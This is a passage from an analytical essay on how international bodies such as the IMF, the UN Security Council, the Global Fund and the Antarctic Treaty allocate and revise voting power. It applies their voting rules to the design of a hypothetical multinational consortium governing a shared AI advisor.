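Other countries can also block a change if they vote together. The ten countries in the BRICS group in 2025, including Brazil, Russia, India and China, have about 16.9 per cent of the votes. But these countries want a change, and a blocking share only lets them prevent one.

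The Articles also prevent the IMF from changing a member's quota without that member's consent, which protects small members as well as large ones. Removing this rule would require the agreement of every member. The IMF therefore shifts shares by raising some quotas faster than others.

### The reform of 2010 and the wait since

In December 2010 the IMF's governors, mostly finance ministers and central bank heads, agreed on the largest shift in quotas in its history. The reform doubled total quotas, from 238.5 billion to 477 billion SDR, while protecting the shares of the poorest members, according to the IMF. It also moved about 6 per cent of quota shares to under-represented countries. China's quota went from sixth largest to third. The United States' share fell by about a quarter of a percentage point, but the country kept enough to block major decisions.

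American law requires Congress to approve a quota change before the government can accept it, and Congress did not approve this one until December 2015. The reform took effect in January 2016, five years after the governors agreed on it and long after most other members had consented.

Members avoided the argument over shares in the next review to raise quotas, the sixteenth. The IMF reported that in December 2023 governors with 92.86 per cent of the voting power backed a 50 per cent increase for every member, which left each country's share unchanged. The American treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, had proposed an equal increase. According to the Bretton Woods Project (2023), a British organisation that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, the United States would agree to shift shares only if China respected the IMF's "roles and norms".

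Even the equal increase has stalled. It takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of quotas consent in writing. By the end of October 2024, 42 members with 36.65 per cent had done so, according to the IMF. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) recorded 132 members with 72.78 per cent a year later. The United States had not consented. Since it has 17.4 per cent of quotas, the other 190 members could all consent and still fall short of 85 per cent.

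Silence counts as refusal under this rule. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela could not consent at that stage, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had not consented.

The executive board can extend the deadline by a simple majority and has done so four times, most recently to 15 November 2026. In April, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase during the year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). A month before the deadline, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to get that approval, as *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reported.

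The promised shift in shares has been delayed further. The governors had asked for possible approaches by June 2025, but the Bretton Woods Project (2025) found that the date had moved to spring 2026 and that the task had shrunk to a set of principles. The IMF published these in April 2026 as the Diriyah Guiding Principles. They call for quota shares that better reflect the world economy and protect the poorest members, while "avoiding excessive change" in any one review (IMF, 2026). Any over-represented country can cite that phrase to argue for moving slowly.

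Governments also disagree about what should count towards a quota. BRICS finance ministers want voluntary contributions left out, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs* (2026). Japan would gain most from including them, since it provides 18.4 per cent of the IMF's main standing credit line but has only 6.5 per cent of quotas. The United States wants a new formula. Recent IMF calculations using the formula agreed in 2008 give it 14 to 15 per cent of quotas, which would end its veto unless the members raised the threshold again.

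The IMF is exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026). Members would settle the matter in the seventeenth review, which should end in 2028. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, warn that members will see the result as illegitimate if it leaves the formula and vote shares unchanged. They also report that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role. If members took as long to ratify a change as they did after 2010, no share would move before about 2034.

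### How the Security Council grew to 15 seats

The UN Charter gave the Security Council 11 seats in 1945. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States got permanent seats, each with a veto, and the General Assembly elected the other six members. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly, and then ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council. The permanent members have no veto in the Assembly, but any one of them can block an amendment by not ratifying it.

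By 1963 the UN had grown from 51 members to more than 110, and about half were African or Asian. These states proposed four more elected seats on the Security Council. In December 1963 the General Assembly adopted the amendment by 97 votes to 11, with four abstentions. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, was the only permanent member to vote in favour.

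All five nevertheless ratified the amendment within 20 months. The Soviet Union, which had objected to changing the Charter while the government in Beijing was shut out of the UN, ratified first. The United States ratified last, on 31 August 1965, and the amendment came into force that day.

The permanent members gave up very little when the Council grew from 11 members to 15. They kept their seats and vetoes, and the number of votes needed to pass a resolution rose from seven to nine. Washington and Moscow also had a strong reason not to refuse, because they were competing for the friendship of the states that had asked for the seats. The change did give the elected members one new power. Nine of the ten can now pass a resolution without a permanent member's vote, as long as no permanent member vetoes it, whereas the old Council had only six elected members, one short of the seven votes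 required.

### The proposals of 2005

Three groups of states put forward rival plans in 2005. Each would have needed the same ratifications as the 1963 amendment.

| Proposal | Total seats | New permanent seats | New elected seats | Veto for new permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Four (Brazil, Germany, India, Japan) | 25 | 6 | 4 | Not before a review 15 years later |
| Uniting for Consensus (including Italy, Pakistan, South Korea and Mexico) | 25 | 0 | 10 | Does not arise |
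| African Union | 26 | 6 | 5 | Yes, while the veto exists |

None of the three 2005 proposals to enlarge the Security Council came to a vote. In the Uniting for Consensus group, Pakistan opposed a permanent seat for India, and Italy opposed one for Germany. The Group of Four needed African votes to reach two thirds of the General Assembly, but the African Union insisted that new permanent members have the veto. The United States and China both opposed the Group of Four's plan, though neither had to block it by refusing to ratify it.

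The permanent members' veto explains only part of the deadlock. The states that wanted to add seats could not agree on who should get them, and each preferred an unchanged Council to one where its rival had a permanent seat.

Africa's 54 states share three elected seats on the Security Council. The African demand for a veto is logical, since a permanent seat without one would leave Africa below the other permanent members. In September 2024 the United States offered support for two permanent African seats, but without the veto. In the Pact for the Future, adopted the same month, UN members promised to treat Africa's under-representation as a priority. Formal negotiations on Council reform began in 2009, but by 2026 they had not produced an amendment for the General Assembly to vote on.

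### The civil aviation council

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, has enlarged its governing council several times. Its Assembly adopted the latest increase, from 36 seats to 40, in October 2016, and it entered into force on 12 June 2026. The increase needed ratification by 128 states, about two thirds of the members, and no particular state had to be among them.

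ICAO's members elect the whole council every three years. They reserve some places for the states that matter most in air transport, but those states still have to win the vote. Russia lost its seat in the 2022 election. Every council member therefore needs to be re-elected to stay, and adding four seats makes that slightly easier.

The enlargement still took almost ten years, and the one before it, from 33 seats to 36, took twelve. Parliaments had little reason to hurry, though no government was holding out for a better deal. Removing vetoes from a consortium's charter would therefore not make it quick to change, and AI changes a lot in ten years.

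ICAO is also an easier case than the others, because a state that cannot follow one of its standards can usually depart from it by notifying the organisation. Governments would fight much harder over seats on a board that decided whether to publish how to make a cobalt substitute.

### Who has to consent

Founders usually set the shares and the rule for changing them at the same time, with a threshold that lets no change pass without their consent. Shares are fractions of a fixed whole, so one member's gain is always a loss for others. If a country that would lose share can block the change, the others have to offer it something or give up.

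The changes that succeeded took little or nothing from any country that could block them alone. The Security Council added seats in 1965 without taking any away. The IMF's 2010 reform took shares mainly from European and other over-represented countries, none of which could block it alone, and barely reduced the United States' share.

Reluctance to lose votes doesn't explain every delay. The equal quota increase of 2023 takes no votes from the United States, but it still needs approval from Congress, which has doubts about committing money to the IMF. A consortium that required national parliaments to ratify every change would face the same domestic politics, even over changes that hurt nobody.

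### Lipscy's theory and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that whether shares move in an institution depends on how easily dissatisfied members could go elsewhere. Any government with money can lend for roads and dams, so the World Bank has to keep its members content. Emergency lending in a financial crisis works better through one large fund with almost every country as a member, so the IMF can ignore complaints.

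Lipscy compared the IMF and the World Bank because they began with nearly the same members and similar shares. Japan's economy grew rapidly after the war, and its share rose faster at the World Bank than at the IMF. That is good evidence for the theory, since Japan was negotiating with largely the same governments at both.

A later test came with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which Chinese president Xi Jinping proposed in October 2013, when Congress had not yet approved the IMF reform. The United States discouraged its allies from joining, but the United Kingdom announced in March 2015 that it would join, and France, Germany and Italy followed within days. The same month, US Treasury Secretary Jack Lew warned Congress that its failure to approve the IMF reform was making allies doubt American commitment. Congress approved the reform in December 2015, and the AIIB's charter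 came into force a week later.

The timing fits Lipscy's theory better than the details do. The AIIB lends for infrastructure and competes with the World Bank, so the theory would predict concessions at the World Bank more than at the IMF. The World Bank had already raised China's share of the votes from about 2.8 to 4.4 per cent in 2010, and China built its own bank anyway. In 2018 the World Bank agreed to raise China's share again, to about 5.7 per cent. The theory predicts such a rise, but it was modest for the world's second-largest economy, and the United States kept its veto.

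The Asian Development Bank, which Japan and the United States lead, is the AIIB's closest competitor, but China's share of the votes there has hardly changed, at a little over 5 per cent. An outside option seems to help a dissatisfied member get concessions, but it does not guarantee them.

Emergency lending fits Lipscy's argument better. In 2014 the BRICS countries created a $100 billion pool to help each other in a currency crisis. A member can draw only 30 per cent of its allotment without an IMF programme, so even the alternative created by the IMF's most powerful critics relies on the IMF.

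China was dissatisfied with its share in existing institutions, but as a founder of the AIIB it took about 30 per cent of the capital and 26 per cent of the votes. The bank's most important decisions need three quarters of the votes, so China can block them alone. But small members got somewhat better terms than at the IMF, because the AIIB distributes 12 per cent of its votes equally.

A shared advisory AI would probably be closer to the IMF than to the World Bank on Lipscy's scale, because so few countries have the compute to build a rival. China could threaten to run its own advisor and might get more votes in return. The Congo could only threaten to join another one, which would give it little leverage unless two consortiums were competing for members. Pressure to change founding shares would therefore mostly help the strongest outsiders.

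### Reviews, formulas and expiry dates

The simplest safeguard is to set a date for reviewing the shares. The IMF's Articles require the governors to review quotas at least every five years, but not to change them. Four of the seven reviews from the tenth to the sixteenth ended without an increase.

The UN Charter's review clause has achieved even less. Article 109 required the General Assembly to consider calling a conference to review the Charter if none had been held within ten years. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one at "an appropriate time", but it never has. A review date has little effect if the old arrangement continues whenever members fail to agree.

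Automatic formulas work better because nobody has to consent to each change. The Council of the European Union updates the population figures it uses for double-majority votes every year. After 1973, Intelsat regularly recalculated members' shares from their use of its satellites, and the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s. But an advisor's founders would have to choose the formula carefully, because recalculating votes by compute would currently raise the American share.

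ICAO has a quick procedure for changing technical standards, which it does not use for council seats. Its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect after a few months unless a majority of member states object. Silence counts as consent, unlike under the IMF's rule. A consortium could put its vote shares in an annex that members change this way, without amending the treaty itself. Some legislatures would resist agreeing in advance to changes they had not seen.

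An expiry date gives outsiders more leverage than any of these. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which a majority of its members had to decide how long to extend it. At the 1995 conference, states without nuclear weapons won new commitments on disarmament, regular reviews and a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. They also agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, so they lost the leverage that an expiry date had given them. Many of them have since complained that the nuclear powers did not honor their commitments.

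If a whole consortium expired, however, the country with the data centres on its territory would keep the advisor. It would be safer to let only the founding shares expire and to write down what replaces them. Suppose the United States began with 52 per cent of the votes, as in Forethought's plan, and the Congo with 0.1 per cent. Each year from the start, every member's share would move a tenth of the way towards the share set by a formula that weighted output and population equally. Members could stop these changes only with two thirds of the states and two thirds of the votes in favour.

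The United States' share would fall by 3.7 percentage points a year towards about 15 per cent. It would drop below half of the votes after one year, and after six the United States could no longer block a two-thirds decision alone. The Congo would reach about 0.7 per cent after ten years. The United States would have to persuade the other members to keep the shares as they were, whereas at the IMF the other members have to persuade the United States to change them.

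Washington would probably reject these numbers, partly because China would be slightly ahead of the United States, at 17 per cent. It would more readily accept a move towards output alone, since the United States would keep 26 per cent, but the Congo would then have less than it started with. A founder might also accept a faster decline in its votes if the charter, like Intelsat's 1964 agreement, barred amendments that made a member pay more without its consent.

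Small members could ask for the IMF's rule that no country's quota can be cut without its consent. A consortium could limit that protection to members with less than, say, 1 per cent of the votes. The Congo's share could then rise with the formula but not fall without its consent, and the largest founders would not get another veto.

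## Boards split between donors, recipients and civil society

Several international funds give donors and recipients equal numbers of votes, and a contested decision needs support from both sides. The IMF, by contrast, gives the most votes to the countries that pay the most. The best-known fund with an equal split is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has financed health programmes in poorer countries since 2002. A consortium with a similar board would let the Democratic Republic of the Congo share control of a shared AI advisor without supplying any compute.

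### The Global Fund's two groups

In its bylaws, the Global Fund (2022) gives its board 20 voting members with one vote each, in two groups of ten:

- The donor group has eight seats for governments, one for private foundations and one for companies.
- The implementer group, for those who carry out the programmes, has seven seats for developing countries, two for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and one for people living with the diseases.

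Eight other members attend without a vote, including the chair, the executive director and officials from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank.

The United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom each have their own donor seat on the Global Fund's board. Other donor governments share seats, according to the fund's *Constituencies*. Canada, for example, sits with Switzerland and Australia. A new donor government can join a voting constituency after giving more than a set amount in two fundraising rounds in a row, under a policy recorded in the fund's *Board Decisions*.

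No donor has more than one vote on the Global Fund's board, however much it gives. The United States provides 33 per cent of the fund's money, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*, and has 5 per cent of the votes. Developing countries' seats are shared by many more countries. Two constituencies represent 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the African Constituency Bureau's *Africa's Voice at the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). More than three quarters of the fund's resources go to Africa, but these countries have only a tenth of the votes.

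### How a contested vote works

The board tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion needs the support of two thirds of the members present in each group to pass. When everyone is present, that means seven of the ten members in each group.

Suppose the donors propose that recipient countries pay for half of their own malaria drugs, and all ten donor members vote for it. In the implementer group, the two African members and the members representing developing-country NGOs and affected communities vote against it, and the other six vote for it. The motion has 16 of the 20 votes but fails because it needs seven from the implementer group. Four donor members could likewise block a spending plan that all ten implementers supported.

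Two opposing constituencies are not enough to block a decision on the Global Fund's board. In July 2021 both African constituencies voted against the framework for the fund's next strategy, and it passed. They explained their vote in *Why the African Constituencies Voted No for the Global Fund Strategy Framework* (2021), published by Aidspan, an organisation that monitors the fund. They wanted separate money for health systems and complained that the framework ignored the role of governments in running the programmes. They had been raising these points for months.

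The bylaws also let the board approve motions without a meeting. Four objections from either group block an ordinary motion, but blocking a motion to refuse funding takes four objections from each group. A refusal would therefore pass even if all ten implementers and three donors objected.

The two-group rule also has an exception for choosing the executive director. Under the procedure for this year's search, a candidate normally needs two thirds of each group (Global Fund, 2026). If the board is deadlocked, it lowers the threshold in steps, down to a simple majority of the whole board. Ten donors and one implementer could then appoint the director, and so could ten implementers and one donor. This matters because the director hires the staff who write the board's proposals.

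### Three other funds

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, began in 1991 as a World Bank programme. Developing countries objected to the bank's voting system, which gives more votes to countries that hold more of its capital, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 May* (2026). They had some leverage because the new climate and biodiversity treaties needed a fund that developing countries would accept. Seventy-three countries agreed in 1994 to make the facility a separate institution with its own rules.

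The Global Environment Facility's (GEF) governing Council has 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. In a formal vote, however, each member casts the votes of the countries it represents, under the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023). To pass, a motion needs support from 60 per cent of all participating countries and from donors of 60 per cent of all the money ever contributed. The EU Council also uses a double majority, but it counts population instead of money.

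The GEF has 186 member governments, so a motion needs 112 votes in favour and 75 governments can block it. Donors that together have given more than 40 per cent of all contributions can also block it. Because every past contribution counts, a new donor gains influence slowly. The first eight fundraising rounds raised about $30 billion, so a country that joined now and gave $1 billion would have about 3 per cent of the votes weighted by contribution.

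The Green Climate Fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Its board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing ones. Until 2019 it could decide only by consensus, so any member could block any decision. It then adopted a voting rule, quoted in full in Bose's *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making* (2019). A motion passes if four fifths of the members voting support it, unless four or more members from either group vote against it. Bose reported that developed countries had made a voting rule a condition for putting more money into the fund. The fund's *Report on the activities of the Co-Chairs* (2019) confirms that the board adopted a procedure and may use it only as a last resort.

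With all 24 members voting, a Green Climate Fund motion needs 20 votes. Four opponents from the same half of the board would defeat it, but two from each half would not. This rule is much stricter than the Global Fund's. If every combination of yes and no votes were equally likely, about 3 in 100 would pass a Global Fund motion and fewer than 1 in 1,000 would pass a Green Climate Fund motion, though real board members agree far more often than this assumes.

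The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, finances preparations for disease outbreaks. In 2022 a World Bank paper suggested that only the founding donors would vote, with the WHO as an observer. The economists Jayati Ghosh and Mariana Mazzucato called this a "deeply retrograde, insular design", according to Transparency International Global Health's *A Scoping Review of Governance Challenges in International Health* (2022). Devex's opinion article *Here we go again* also called for lower-income countries and civil society to have full voting rights.

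Donors changed the Pandemic Fund's design before it opened. Its *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022) gives nine votes to donor governments, nine to governments that could receive money, one to philanthropies and two to civil society. A contested decision needs two thirds of the votes from donors and philanthropies combined, and two thirds of those from recipients and civil society combined. If everyone is present, that means seven of ten votes in the first group and eight of eleven in the second.

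The fund divides total government contributions by nine, the number of donor seats, and gives a seat to each country that contributed more than the result. It repeats the calculation with the remaining money and seats until no country exceeds the threshold, and the remaining donors share the seats that are left. Governments had pledged roughly $1.36 billion by September 2022, so the first threshold would have been about $150 million. Only the United States and the European Commission had pledged more, at $450 million each. The next threshold would have been about $66 million, which Italy exceeded with €100 million. Italy would therefore have had the same vote as the United States for less than a quarter of the money.

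The Pandemic Fund can't approve new grants after 8 September 2030 unless its board and the World Bank agree to extend it. Four recipient members could hold up an extension to get better terms, but the threat would not be very convincing, because their countries would lose the grants.

### Seats for people who are not governments

The Global Fund, the Pandemic Fund, the UN's AIDS programme (UNAIDS) and the International Labour Organization (ILO) all give seats to people who do not represent a government. They differ in whether these people can vote and in who chooses them.

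| Body | Non-government seats | Vote? | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | Two NGOs, one for affected communities, one for companies, one for foundations | Yes | Each group, by its own process |
| Pandemic Fund | Two for civil society, one for philanthropies | Yes | Civil society groups and philanthropies themselves |
| UNAIDS | Five NGOs | No | The NGO delegation, after an open call |
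| ILO conference | One employer and one worker from each country | Yes | Each government, in agreement with the main employers' and workers' organisations |

The Global Fund's NGO and community members have three of the ten votes in the implementer group. Blocking a motion takes four, so they need the support of one developing-country government. Developing countries hold the other seven votes, which are just enough to pass a motion within the group if all seven agree. The Pandemic Fund's two civil society members need the support of two governments to block a motion.

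Global Fund board members represent their constituencies but must also act in the best interests of the fund. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) reports on the July meeting to civil society groups that did not attend. Those groups can see from such reports what their delegates did, but can't vote them out as citizens can vote out a government. Campaign groups organised the nomination process for the Pandemic Fund's first civil society members, as Pandemic Action Network's *The Pandemic Fund Action Hub* describes.

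The UNAIDS board has 22 member states with votes. Its five NGO delegates, three of them from developing countries, can speak, propose wording and present their own annual report, but they cannot vote. The board nearly always decides by consensus, so the NGOs' lack of a vote would matter most when governments disagreed with them and were ready to vote.

The ILO, which sets international labour standards, has the oldest arrangement, dating from 1919. Every member state sends four delegates to its yearly conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes separately, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. If a government sends a worker but no employer, or the reverse, that delegate may speak but not vote. This rule discourages governments from sending only the side they prefer.

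Adopting a labour treaty takes two thirds of the votes cast. Employers and workers each have a quarter of the delegates, so neither group can block a treaty alone, but either can with the support of about one in six government delegates.

Governments formally nominate all four of their country's delegates to the ILO conference, which is a serious weakness in countries without independent trade unions. Other delegates can challenge a nomination, and the conference can reject it by a two-thirds vote. The United States left the ILO in 1977, partly because it thought some countries' delegates were not independent of their governments, and returned in 1980.

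### Evidence that the seats changed decisions

Survey experiments can test whether civil society seats make an institution look fairer, but it is harder to show that a seat changed a decision. Most of these boards decide by consensus, so voting records usually don't show which member won an argument.

In July 2019 the Green Climate Fund's board considered a request from the African Development Bank for $18.5 million in loans and $1.5 million in grants to help women farmers in Ghana cope with drought. Bose reports that board members from Saudi Arabia, Tanzania and Liberia asked why a project for such vulnerable people relied on loans. The board approved the project but recognised that the grant share could rise. At the same meeting the member from Iran objected to letting national sanctions restrict the fund's payments, and the board changed its instructions to staff to address this.

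Donors can use their seats in the same way. The Liberian member recalled that at an earlier meeting, developed countries had cut another project's grant from $9.8 million to $2 million.

In February 2026, the Global Fund's board also appears to have acted without the support of its largest donor, the United States. It approved priorities for its "catalytic investments", which include work on human rights and on groups at high risk of infection. Anonymous sources cited in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* (Djoko Kamgain, 2026) said the United States had not supported this. If so, a country that had pledged 41 per cent of the latest round could not block the decision. But the board set aside only $260 million for these investments, about 2 per cent of its funds for the period, and did not fund some of the priorities.

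The ILO offers the clearest case of a non-government group blocking action. In 2012 the employers, who disputed that an ILO treaty protects the right to strike, would not agree on which countries' labour records a conference committee should examine. For the first time since 1926, the committee examined none. Employers had less success in 1996, when they abstained as a group on a treaty for people who work at home. It passed, but few countries have ratified it.

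These cases show that members without much money can delay decisions, change their wording and sometimes protect a programme. There is less evidence that they can get a large new programme approved if donors do not want it.

### Money, agendas and mandates

Critics argue that equal votes mean little while donors decide how much to give. The Global Fund asked for $18 billion in its latest round and raised $11.34 billion, or 63 per cent. The GEF received initial pledges of $3.9 billion in 2026, down from $5.3 billion in the previous round. Neither board could vote to make a donor pay more. If the Global Fund closes, its bylaws require its remaining assets to go back to the donors for similar purposes.

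This objection is largely right about the size of the budget but much weaker about how the fund spends it. Once a government has paid, the money sits in a trust account at the World Bank, and the donor has one vote on its use. But the donor can still threaten to give less next time. Aidspan's *54th Global Fund Board meeting* (2026) argues that shrinking aid and US influence are pushing the fund toward narrower priorities, and that African countries bear some of the risk.

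The agenda also gives staff power, because they write most proposals and members mostly react to them. The Global Fund's *Updated Catalytic Investments for the 2026-2028 allocation period Grant Cycle 8 (GC8)* records the approval of a staff recommendation, although the staff paper was in its second revision, which suggests that members had already won some changes. GFAN (2025), a network of groups that campaign for the fund, reports that civil society observers found only one substantive vote at the board's May 2025 meeting and more closed sessions than before.

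Staff can propose changes to a board's voting rule. GCERF, a fund in Geneva that supports local work against violent extremism, planned to require a majority in each of two groups, with donors and companies in one and recipients and NGOs in the other. Its staff then proposed a simple majority of the whole board "for the sake of simplicity", according to GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015). A consortium that wanted parity would have to put the rule in its founding treaty, where neither staff nor a temporary majority could remove it.

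Another complaint is that nobody elected the NGOs, and that a well-funded organisation with good English and an office in Geneva is more likely to win a seat than a village clinic. The African constituencies wrote in 2021 that civil society organisations cannot replace governments. But some governments are unelected too, and people persecuted by their own government may have no other representative. Together, these are good reasons to give NGOs a few votes but keep them below a blocking share, as the Global Fund does. Transparency International Global Health's *Why the World Bank’s Pandemic Fund Must Get Governance and Accountability Right* criticised the fund for giving civil society only two of its 21 votes.

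### A parity board for the advisor

Suppose the consortium had a board split between states that supply compute and states that only use the answers. The members again vote on whether to publish the cobalt recipe, which stays secret unless the proposal passes. The table applies each fund's rule, assuming that everyone votes and, for the GEF's rule, that all 193 UN members have joined.

| Rule | Needed to publish | Opponents the Congo needs, including its own representative |
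|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | 7 of 10 contributors and 7 of 10 recipients and NGOs | 4 of the 10 recipients and NGOs |
| Pandemic Fund | 7 of 10 contributors and 8 of 11 recipients and NGOs | 4 of the 11 recipients and NGOs |
| Green Climate Fund | 20 of 24, with fewer than 4 against in each half | 4 of the 12 developing countries |
| GEF | 116 states, and states with 60 per cent of compute | 78 states |

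Under the Global Fund's rule, the Congo would share an African seat with about twenty other countries and would first have to persuade them. The other African seat might then vote the same way, but the Congo would still need two more votes, perhaps from an NGO and from the region that includes Indonesia, which also mines cobalt. Most countries in the other regions buy batteries and sell no cobalt, so the Congo could easily fall short.

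The Green Climate Fund's seats would suit the Congo better. Africa has three of the 12 developing-country seats, and the least developed countries, which include the Congo, have one. Those four members could block the proposal if they agreed. The GEF's rule would be the hardest for the Congo to use, since all 54 African states would need 24 others to block the proposal. The United States has enough compute to meet the compute threshold alone, or to prevent others from meeting it.

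The GEF's rule would also be the easiest for Washington to accept. The Pandemic Fund's formula would give the United States one contributor seat out of nine, the same as China, although China has far less compute. The United States has accepted a single vote at the Global Fund, but its latest pledge there, $4.6 billion, is less than half a per cent of what the world spends on AI in a year. Contributors to an advisor would also be much less willing than health fund donors to let recipients block them, because they would want answers for themselves, while the donors are paying for services to other people.

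A consortium could therefore use parity only for decisions that affect outsiders most, such as which questions the advisor refuses and who sees the answers. Contributors could keep control over how much compute they supply. But unlike a donor, who can't recover a grant that the World Bank already holds, a country could switch off the data centres on its territory after losing a vote. Contributors could reduce this danger by committing computing time several years ahead and placing some of the chips in other countries, under a trustee that follows the board's instructions.

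Companies would also need a place on the board, since five American firms own most of the world's AI compute. If each of the five had one of the ten contributor seats, any four could block the board. Three seats would be too few to do that, and a single shared seat, as at the Global Fund, would leave them little influence. Under the ILO's model, a Congolese delegation might include a mining company and a miners' union, and the union could vote against publishing the recipe even if the government had made a deal to support it.

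The Congo would do worse if recipes went out automatically, because it would then need seven votes from each group to delay one. The Global Fund's different rules for spending and refusing to spend are a possible model for a remedy. If the consortium treated a motion to delay a release like a motion to refuse funding, the delay would take effect unless four members of each group objected, so the contributors could not defeat it alone. The charter would have to limit each delay to, say, six months, to stop a few members from keeping useful answers secret indefinitely.

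Emergencies, such as a flaw in banking software, would need an exception. The Global Fund lets its chair and vice-chair act for the board between meetings when a decision can't wait. One comes from each voting group, and the groups swap positions every three years. If the two disagree, the chair decides. A consortium could adopt this for warnings about urgent dangers, but it would have to define them narrowly. Otherwise, a chair from the contributors' group could claim that releasing the cobalt recipe was urgent and publish it before the Congo's representative had seen the proposal.

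## Partial membership: the Antarctic Treaty, CERN and the AI safety institutes

Founders who refused a parity board could still offer the Democratic Republic of the Congo a lesser status, such as associate member or observer. The Congo could then attend some of the consortium's meetings and read some of its papers, but not vote. The Antarctic Treaty has had a class of non-voting members since the 1960s, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has two. Some researchers have proposed a similar division for the international AI summits.

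### A vote for doing research

Twelve states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Argentina, Chile and South Africa, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, protects freedom of research and freezes the territorial claims of seven of the signatories. Any UN member may join, but joining does not bring a vote. The treaty has 58 parties, according to Ferrada's *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (2026). Half are "consultative parties", which make the decisions. The treaty binds the other 29, the non-consultative parties, just as much, according to *Non-State Actors, Non-Consultative Parties and their Participation in the Antarctic Treaty*.

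The 12 signatories have a permanent right to vote. A state that joins later must meet three conditions:

1. It must conduct "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. It keeps its vote only while the research continues, according to the United Nations' printed text of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959).
2. Since 1998 it must also have accepted the treaty's environmental protocol, which bans mining.
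3. All the existing consultative parties must agree to admit it.

Under the Antarctic Treaty, as at Intelsat, votes depend on contributions, but only up to a threshold. Once a country has done enough research to qualify for a vote, further research earns it no more votes. Decisions need consensus, so any of the 29 voting countries can block one. Each therefore has an equal share of the voting power, 3.4 per cent, whether it is the United States or Uruguay.

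Non-consultative parties have been able to attend the regular meetings since 1983. Every party must tell all the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel it sends. But only consultative parties can appoint inspectors, who may enter any station at any time. The consultative parties can also amend the treaty by unanimous agreement among themselves, and a non-consultative party that does not ratify the amendment within two years counts as having withdrawn. Since 1991 any consultative party has been able to call a review conference of all the parties, but the conference's proposals would still need ratification by every consultative party.

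The third condition has become the hardest to meet. At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, Belarus, Canada and Türkiye applied for a vote, and none got one. The last country to succeed was the Czech Republic, in 2014. Ukraine is a consultative party, and Belarus supported Russia's invasion of it. Russia and China have questioned whether Canada does enough research. Ferrada argues that the Canadian and Belarusian applications became linked, so that opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely. Russia's objection has some basis, since Canada has no research station of its own in Antarctica. But the treaty does not define "substantial" research, so a consultative party can present a political refusal as a scientific one.

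### Malaysia's campaign at the UN

In September 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community. He suggested that the UN run it, or that the states already there act as trustees for everyone else. A year later Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda got "the question of Antarctica" onto the Assembly's agenda. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly sent representatives to ask the UN Secretary-General, in effect, to leave the Antarctic Treaty alone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'*.

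*The Antarctica Question in the United Nations* (Hayashi, 1986) sets out both sides' arguments. Hayashi was a legal adviser at the UN mission of Japan, a consultative party, and thought many of the early criticisms rested on misunderstandings. Malaysia argued that most states could not afford substantial research in Antarctica, and questioned whether any group of countries could appoint itself to manage a continent. Others complained of secret meetings, particularly the talks on mining rules. Many developing countries had still been colonies when the treaty was signed in 1959. According to the United Nations record, one delegate in the 1984 debate called it unjust that they should "abide by decisions made without our involvement". The Antarctic Sun recalled that critics also objected that the treaty covered everything done in Antarctica and that no other body could review it.

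Britain replied that the consultative parties' decisions nearly always restricted only what those parties could do, so nobody outside lost anything. It also thought it unreasonable to let countries with no activity in Antarctica block decisions that others would have to carry out. This defence was good for rules on waste or wildlife but weaker for the mining talks, where the parties were deciding about resources that other states also wanted. A consortium could use the same defence for barring its own members from asking for weapon designs, but not for publishing the cobalt recipe, because the Congo would bear the loss.

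### Admission and its effects

Brazil and India became consultative parties to the Antarctic Treaty in September 1983, about two months before the first full UN debate, and China followed in 1985. A US diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that one could imagine Mexico, China and Nigeria being admitted. The newspaper described this as a way to co-opt opposition in the third world. Mexico and Nigeria have never joined.

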